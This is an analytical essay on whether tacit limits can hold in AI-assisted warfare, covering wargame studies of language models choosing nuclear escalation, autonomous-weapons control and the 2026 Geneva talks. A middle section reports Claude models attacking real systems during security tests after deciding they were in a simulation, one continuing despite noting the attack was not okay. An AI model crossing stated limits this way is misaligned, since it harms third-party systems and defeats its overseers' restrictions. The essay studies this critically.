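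### What the game rewarded

The game usually rewarded breaking a limit. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. If both sides fought an all-out conventional war, neither gained an advantage from escalation, but if one of them used a nuclear weapon instead, it gained territory. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not include deaths. Making a concession lost territory, so the models' refusal to make one may have been good play.

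Another rule gave the models a reason to cross the nuclear threshold. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after either side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne meant this to preserve the firebreak between conventional and nuclear war by giving threats less weight than actual use. But it also meant that a side could give its threats their full effect by using a nuclear weapon.

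The two sides in the game also had almost no shared interest that a limit could protect, since one side's gain was the other's loss. The main exception was that the game ended in mutual destruction if both chose strategic nuclear war on the same turn. That may be partly why the limit the models mostly kept was the one against strategic nuclear war.

The effect of deadlines is roughly what the theory of repeated games predicts, because retaliation can't deter anyone on the last turn. However, the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. According to one briefing, the nuclear taboo "exists for good reason" but, in the face of national annihilation, "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. GPT-5.2's restraint clearly depended on the situation, but we don't know how much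 of the change was due to the deadlines.

We also don't know what people would have done, because no matched human group played the same games. Human players, too, tend to favour action in wargames, and many members of the public support nuclear strikes in some survey scenarios. A 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiment as finding that models' responses can be more aggressive than the experts' and shift when the scenario changes. That gives some reason to worry, but we can't infer from it how experts would have scored on Payne's ladder.

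Twenty-one games is also a small sample, and newer models have replaced all three he tested, including a May 2025 version of Claude.

### The same model in other tests

Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and gave them to eight models. For each escalation scenario, they asked what a named nuclear state should do and offered five answers: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a threat of nuclear force, or the use of nuclear force. They asked every question five times with the answers in random order and collected about 380,000 responses.

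The models chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of the escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 was tested in this experiment, in Payne's games and in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). Its results differed greatly across the three.

| Test | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
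|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Win a dispute lasting up to 40 turns | 17% of games reached 450 or higher |
| Payne, with deadline | Win before time runs out | 100% of games reached 450 or higher |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Choose the last move, with a certain win from launching | 93–100% of answers, depending on the scenario and language |

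Some of the gap arises because one figure counts whole games and the other counts single answers. Suppose each choice carries an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use. In a game of 16 turns, about the average length in Payne's tournament, the two sides make 32 choices, so at least one side would use a nuclear weapon in 1 − 0.98³² = 48 percent of games. That is about half the 95 percent Payne reports, but it shows how an adviser that looks safe on any one question could be dangerous over a long crisis.

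The models' advice in the benchmark was also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases a model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An enemy can't form reliable expectations about a government whose advice can change from one run to the next. But consistency doesn't guarantee restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 percent of those answers.

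The models' recommendations depended more on which state they were advising than on extra sentences about existential threats or nuclear strikes. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the states' real doctrines, so Jensen and colleagues don't call it a bias. For instance, a quarter of the answers they reviewed for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

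In a small follow-up, the researchers added "None of the above" to the options and let the models propose something else. On arms control, where the original choice was to cooperate or not, the models took the new option in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Tacit limits are conditional in the same way. Because the original options left out conditional cooperation, the main results may understate how readily models would suggest it.

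### A launch that nobody could punish

In Touchent's experiment, two invented countries compete for a resource, and only one has nuclear weapons. The model advises that country on the last move of a ten-round game whose first nine rounds are already fixed. If it recommends a launch, the opponent disappears and the model's side wins. Because the opponent cannot retaliate, any restraint in this game is closer to a taboo than to a tacit limit.

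Touchent gave nine models the same task in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each version. The table shows the share of runs in which each of four models recommended a launch.

| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Winning: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
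| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

Using Japanese made no real difference to five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, which recommended a launch in most or nearly all runs regardless of language. It had a large effect on the Claude models, and on Gemini Pro when its side was already winning.

The Japanese answers often mentioned civilians or ethics, although the prompt did not. In one, Claude Sonnet wrote that there was no reason to accept the "moral cost" of a launch. Moral language was associated with restraint in English too. When its side was winning, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 English runs that contained moral words and in 11 of the 17 that did not. This doesn't prove that the words caused the restraint, since the model produced the reasoning and the decision together.

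Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings has shaped what the models associate with nuclear weapons in Japanese. But the models' reasoning almost never mentions the bombings, and Hiroshima appears once in 8,646 answers. A Claude model also translated the prompts, so differences in wording may explain some of the effect on Claude, but Gemini's change suggests that wording isn't the only cause.

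Changing the language does not reliably make models more restrained. Using French reduced Sonnet's launches to zero when its side was winning, but raised Gemini Pro's from 53 to 100 percent. Just telling Sonnet to reason in English raised its rate in the same scenario from 40 to 93 percent. Telling it to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, brought the rate down to 37 percent. Two allied headquarters that consulted the same model in different languages might get different advice about where to stop, and neither would have an obvious way to find out.

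### Instructions that reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether small changes to a prompt can make a model less aggressive, just as others can make it more so. They used a wargame from an influential 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In the original study, a single model played all eight invented countries in each game, choosing from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. All five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. GPT-4-Base was the worst. It was also the only one without reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This fits Payne's guess that GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline came from such training.

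Elbaum and Panter used a small model, Mistral 7B, and expected it to be harder to restrain than the earlier ones. They first lowered its temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects each word choice, from 1 to 0.01. This reduced the average escalation score by 48 percent. In separate runs, they left the temperature at 1 and told the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting. This reduced the score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 percent.

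Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that some of the escalation in the earlier work is easy to remove. However, a single model played all eight countries, each with the calming instruction, and no country tried to take advantage of another that held back. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 held back against opponents that did take advantage, and when there was no deadline, it lost every game against another model. Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, or test whether they could respond believably to violations, which a tacit limit also requires.

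### Why the results differ

Models may escalate in some simulations and not in others for several reasons. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, while the doubts officials express in private rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie add that games played only by models are evidence about models and provide little evidence about how people would fight a nuclear war.

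League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the design of the games rather than from the models. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute and let them set their own aims. The players found ways out of the crisis, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They found ways out again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also describe their moves freely, while Payne's had to choose from a list, so League and Dawson can't say which difference mattered.

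Jensen and colleagues also gave the models a list of options, but asked for a recommendation without telling them to win, and nuclear use was rare. This is weak evidence that the instruction to win matters more than the list. Training data can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-5.2 had the same training data in all three of its tests.

The choice of model matters as well as the design of the game. In Touchent's level game, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English and GPT-5.2 always did, although both had the same rules and the same order to win, so the difference must come from the models or their training. The goal seems to create a reason to cross the line, while the model's training seems to affect how strong that reason has to be.

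League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately. This would cost little and reveal a good deal about the effect of each. Even if the goal is the main cause, that would not be very reassuring, because a military staff usually has an aim and would give it to its software.

League and Dawson also describe a more basic problem with using models to anticipate an enemy. In their Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A commander relying on a model that repeats history in this way might expect an enemy to treat a river as a limit because an earlier enemy did.

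### A real boundary mistaken for a simulated one

Models may use nuclear weapons in simulations because the scenarios are recognizably fictional and nobody will die, and they might be more careful in a real crisis. Touchent found that several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike but would discuss the same decision as a move in a board game.

That defence assumes that a model can tell a simulation from reality and will act on the difference. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access. The limit came from an instruction, not a tacit understanding between enemies, but the models' reasoning is still relevant because each model had to decide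 whether the limit applied to what it was doing.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 found plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real but usually took it as a sign of a very elaborate simulation. At one point it noted that attacking the real service would not be okay, then decided that it was probably in a simulation and continued. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to other copies of the model, one piece at a time and without the earlier history, they judged 79 percent of it to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in about 1 percent of its actions.

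Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with stronger evidence. At one decision, this evidence led the model to say that its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but didn't significantly change how often it went ahead. As in Payne's games, the model could recognise a limit and still cross it. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated route.

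The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model decided it was on a copy of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped at once. Its stopping may have been luck, because it carried on in most replays.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what the model wrote. The same caution applies to the roughly 780,000 words of reasoning that Payne collected, so the models' actions in his games are firmer evidence than their explanations for them.

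In these hacking exercises, the models had orders to attack something, and Anthropic found no sign that they pursued their own goals or tried to hide what they had done. In a later recreation of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when Anthropic gave it a reminder of the allowed targets immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A headquarters staff that consults a model throughout a long crisis should therefore repeat the limits before every decision, because a limit stated only at the start may lose much of its effect.

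## Whether human control can itself become a limit

A person who has to approve each attack may notice an outdated map or doubt a false alarm. Enemies might therefore come to expect each other to keep a person in charge of every decision to kill. That rule would be harder to check than "no gas", though it sounds almost as simple. Soldiers who find a gas shell know the enemy has broken the rule against gas, but a drone strike looks the same whether or not a person chose the target.

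### Why an enemy can't see who decided

Autonomous weapons can look just like piloted ones, and an owner can change the software after an inspection. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, adds that almost any weapon can have autonomous functions and that parts of the system may be running somewhere else. An inspector who examined a drone on its launcher might miss those parts.

Cold War inspectors had a similar problem with missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from the outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, because the two carried different arrangements of warheads. The paper points out that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers are trying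 to work out what a neural network does from its internal structure, but their methods don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

An enemy could still learn something from how the weapons behave. Suppose it jams the radio link to every approaching drone. If pilots choose the targets, 30 percent of the drones still hit something, because the pilot had locked on before the link failed. If the drones choose their own targets, 60 percent hit something. A single hit only doubles the odds that the drones are autonomous, but six hits from ten jammed drones raise the odds about sevenfold, and 60 hits from 100 raise them more than a hundred-million-fold.

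So an army might detect a general practice even if it could never prove any individual violation. Such evidence would suit a slow review of the whole record much better than instant retaliation. But the calculation assumes that the army knows both percentages. If the enemy adopted a better lock-on system, the first percentage would rise, and the enemy would look guilty even though it had broken no rule.

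### Four places to draw the line

A limit based on human control could cover all autonomous weapons or only some uses of them. The table compares four versions.

| Proposed limit | Could an enemy see a violation? | Could small steps erode it? | What would an army give up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons | Rarely | Yes, and many armies are already past it | Automatic missile defences and drones that choose targets under jamming |
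| None aimed at people | Sometimes | Yes, by way of vehicles with people in them | Machines that hunt soldiers on foot |
| None outside a set area | Only if the limit covers every armed drone | Less easily, if the edge is a coast or a border | Long-range attacks on moving targets |
| No machine authority over nuclear launch | Almost never | Yes, by way of warnings and advice | Very little, for most governments |

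A complete ban on autonomous weapons would normally be the easiest limit to recognise, but it is too late for one because warships have for decades carried guns that fire at incoming missiles without human input. Some governments tried to keep these guns out of the debate by calling them "automatic" instead of "autonomous", but Sauer notes that engineers have no agreed way of separating the two. A ban would also require armies to give up more than the bans on blinding lasers and landmines did, because autonomy would let one person operate hundreds of machines and would remove the delay between a distant operator's command and the weapon's response.

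A ban on autonomous weapons that target people has more moral force. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice" (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The words "or in practice" matter because a drone that is only allowed to attack trucks will still kill drivers. An army could also widen the permitted targets from tanks to trucks to motorcycles, and a person on a motorcycle is hardly different from a person on foot.

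Some evidence suggests that people in rival countries share this intuition. In polling that Sauer cites from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 52 percent of Americans, 59 percent of Chinese and 60 percent of Russians opposed autonomous weapons. Most opponents objected on moral grounds, and fewer worried about escalation. The campaign is not a neutral pollster, and people can oppose a weapon without expecting the enemy to refrain from using it. Still, a limit that people in all three countries recognise has an advantage over one that only Americans recognise.

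Observers can tell whether armies are keeping to a geographical limit only if it bars all armed drones from an area, piloted or autonomous. Everyone can see where a drone crashed, but if piloted drones are allowed there, the wreckage doesn't prove a violation. Armies might accept a ban on all armed drones over a stretch of sea or along a neutral country's border, but probably not over the land behind a front, where both sides in Ukraine rely on drones.

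### Nuclear launch and the 2024 statement

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not joined it. The Lima statement was a single sentence in each government's account of the meeting and included no way to check compliance.

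In December 2024 the US Congress wrote a related policy into its annual defence law, stating that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive action by people. Biden left office the next month, and his agreement to the Lima statement does not commit his successor. Russia was not part of that statement. The wider framework for nuclear arms control has also weakened. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian warheads but never included China, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note.

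The statement is easy to keep because few leaders want to hand the decision to a machine. That makes it more likely to last but less of a tacit limit, since each government would probably keep control whatever the other did. A country that feared losing its leaders in a first strike would have the strongest reason to break the limit. If it built an automatic system to make its threat of retaliation believable, it would have to tell the enemy, which would reveal the violation. However, the Soviet Union kept Dead Hand, its partly automated system, secret during the Cold War. Even in secret, the system could reassure Soviet leaders that retaliation would follow if they waited to confirm an attack.

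"The decision to use" is also narrow because it covers only the last step, not the software a leader would use to judge whether an attack is under way. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon plan to connect its forces through one network, in which AI would organise and analyse incoming information for commanders. Part of the plan is to integrate nuclear command and communications. A president could make the final decision, as the Lima statement requires, but base it entirely on a machine's summary.

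Conventional weapons can put pressure on the nuclear limit too. Sauer gives the example of Sea Hunter, an unmanned American ship developed in a program to track submarines continuously. Whether such ships could ever find enough submarines is disputed. But a government that believes its missile submarines are being tracked may feel it must use them before it loses them, even though people on both sides still control every launch.

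### Regulating control instead of a kind of weapon

Sauer thinks diplomats were wrong to spend years looking for a definition of autonomous weapons, because autonomy has no fixed form. Arms control treaties used to define an object, such as a missile, and then count or ban it. Sauer instead proposes a legal duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The question would then be which steps in an attack a machine may perform, and in what circumstances.

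Sauer's two examples show why the answer varies. A frigate's defences may select and shoot down anti-ship missiles on their own for short periods on the open sea, where there is little else to hit. The crew still has control because of the system's design and the way it is used. With an AI-assisted gun on a tank in a city, by contrast, someone who understands the situation would have to trigger every shell. Sauer suggests that states first agree on the general duty, then compare real weapons and scenarios, and finally write rules that depend on the weapon, its targets, its surroundings and the length of the mission.

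Sauer also gives a moral reason for the duty. He argues that a machine that kills a person treats the victim as a data point, which violates human dignity even if the victim is a soldier and a lawful target. He allows an exception for a ship's crew fighting for survival, whose automatic defences might hit a piloted aircraft among the incoming missiles.

This is a better basis for law than a list of forbidden machines, which engineers would soon get around. An army could build it into its training and software, and its own lawyers could check compliance. It is much less useful as a limit between enemies. A rule that changes with the target and the surroundings has no obvious stopping place, and the enemy can't see whether the person who fired the tank's gun understood the situation. The American standard has the same weakness, because the Pentagon decides what counts as "appropriate levels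 of human judgment over the use of force" (US Department of Defense, 2018).

A government could combine the two approaches by adopting Sauer's duty for its own forces and trying to agree with its enemy on a simpler limit, such as keeping armed drones out of a particular strait.

### What states agreed in Geneva in November 2026

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ran past its scheduled end into the early hours of Saturday 21 November.

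The chair of a preparatory expert group reported that it had adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch (2026) complained that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the report. The final version dropped references to the design and development of the weapons, and to whether they are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Traceability also matters for tacit limits, because it would make a claim of accident easier to support.

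Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the text had become a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed to understand. During the night it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, a draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three the draft contained neither.

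The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will do this in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to the legal news site Jurist. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the work should distinguish weapons the law already forbids from those it permits but could regulate.

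The United States had asked for five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. In a working paper quoted by Edwards, it argued that states could adopt non-binding rules faster and update them as technology changed, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. In the same paper, it denied that anyone had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate and argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. Breaking Defense (2023) reported an older worry that a treaty would hold back only the countries that obeyed it.

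Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It had blocked the conference's agenda on the first day, and the head of its delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Russia had also voted against a UN General Assembly draft resolution on the subject in 2024, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) called the draft's goal "unacceptable".

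The states that want a treaty reply that nobody wrote the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The states that want a treaty are also concerned about speed. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," the Brazilian ambassador said in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) cites blinding lasers as proof that a ban works best before a weapon is in wide use. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) argued in August that there was still time, although armies were already deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. That deployment weakens the comparison with lasers.

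Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty should now pursue one elsewhere. They would get clearer rules sooner, because no single country could block them. But Russia and the United States would probably stay out, as they did with the mine treaty. The consensus rule produces weak texts, but when one passes, the countries whose autonomous weapons are most likely to face each other in a war have at least chosen not to block it.

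Whether a text can support a tacit limit may depend more on its wording than on its legal status. A non-binding text could give enemies a ready-made rule, as the Geneva Protocol did for gas, if it contained one short, memorable prohibition. The American wish to keep updating the rules makes this harder, because enemies can't form steady expectations about a rule that keeps changing.

### When practice gets there first

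Armies are deciding every day how much to leave to machines, while diplomats argue over wording. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss (2022) argue that such decisions set norms, or standards of appropriate behaviour, before the law does. They distinguish the legal order, the rules states have deliberately agreed, from a wider normative order that also grows out of repeated practice, often without debate.

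Bode and Huelss's main precedent is the armed drone. No treaty bans it, so its legality depends on how an army uses it. Once some states had drones, they began to treat the targeted killing of individuals abroad as acceptable, and justified it by reinterpreting established legal terms such as "imminent attack". Bode and Huelss think states now agree less about what those terms mean than they did a decade before, and expect autonomous weapons to create more areas of dispute.

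History mostly supports the view that states regulate weapons only after using them. Of the four weapons compared, states banned only blinding lasers before using them in war. They regulated submarines, gas and nuclear weapons afterward. But practice can also strengthen a rule, as it did at the Yalu River in the Korean War.

Military practice is likely to set precedents for autonomous weapons but not for human control. If an army has a person approve every strike for a year, its enemy sees only the strikes and has no precedent of restraint to copy. But when an army uses a weapon that plainly chooses its own targets, or advertises one to attract buyers, everyone finds out. Restraint can set a precedent only if governments make it visible, which they can do partly by talking about it.

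### Hotlines, markings and an incidents agreement

Governments can talk to an enemy without agreeing to give up any weapon, through arrangements that diplomats call confidence-building measures. Fujimoto and Benz describe these as reducing risk through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits, and suggest they may suit military AI while countries are still working out how they want to use it.

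The best-known measure is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying, so that the Soviets would not mistake them for an attack. A similar message could explain that a swarm of drones had lost contact with its operators.

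A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline is also too slow to stop machines a few hundred metres apart from firing on each other, though it could still reach the people who have to decide what to do after the first shots.

Markings could make some differences visible. Ships that can't manoeuvre normally already show two red lights, one above the other, at night. A similar signal could tell an approaching captain that a vessel has no crew, or that software is steering it and nobody will answer the radio. In peacetime, an owner has good reason to show the signal honestly, because it wants to avoid a collision. But if rivals think it acceptable to shoot at unmanned craft, the owner might leave the light off or put a few sailors on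 board. In a war, neither side will show lights that reveal its boats to the enemy.

The most developed idea is an agreement on autonomous incidents, which Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in 2021. They modelled it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after their navies had harassed each other for years. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past the carrier Essex.

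The agreement required captains to stay well clear of each other's formations and to use agreed signals when manoeuvring close by. It barred them from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and barred pilots from making mock attacks on those ships. The two navies were to meet every year to review complaints. The agreement set no minimum distance and did not limit which weapons either navy could have.

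The agreement appears to have worked. American naval officials reported fewer dangerous incidents afterwards, and in 1985 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called it a quiet success. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the American and Soviet fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean and tracked each other closely, but neither opened fire. Several other NATO countries later signed similar agreements with Moscow.

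None of this proves that the agreement was the cause, because relations between the superpowers were improving at the time and there is no similar pair of navies without an agreement for comparison. The agreement also couldn't stop a collision that a government wanted. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

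The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. They agreed on rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and added rules for aircraft in 2015. In 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had carried out over 180 risky intercepts in two years, more than in the previous decade. Written rules seem to help when both sides want to avoid incidents, but much less when one side uses incidents to make a point.

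The 1972 model suits machines in one respect, because it regulated behaviour that a rival could see. An agreement could likewise require unmanned craft to keep clear of other vessels and never point weapons at them, whether a person or a program was steering. Each navy could bring its own recordings of the other's craft to the yearly meeting.

But the sailors of 1972 could drown in a collision, which gave them a reason to keep clear that doesn't apply to uncrewed boats. A government that can afford to lose a few boats may let them take more risks, so an agreement would probably need to make the owner pay for any damage. It would also work only between countries that are not at war with each other, such as Russia and NATO members during the war in Ukraine, because pointing weapons at enemy ships is a normal part of naval combat.
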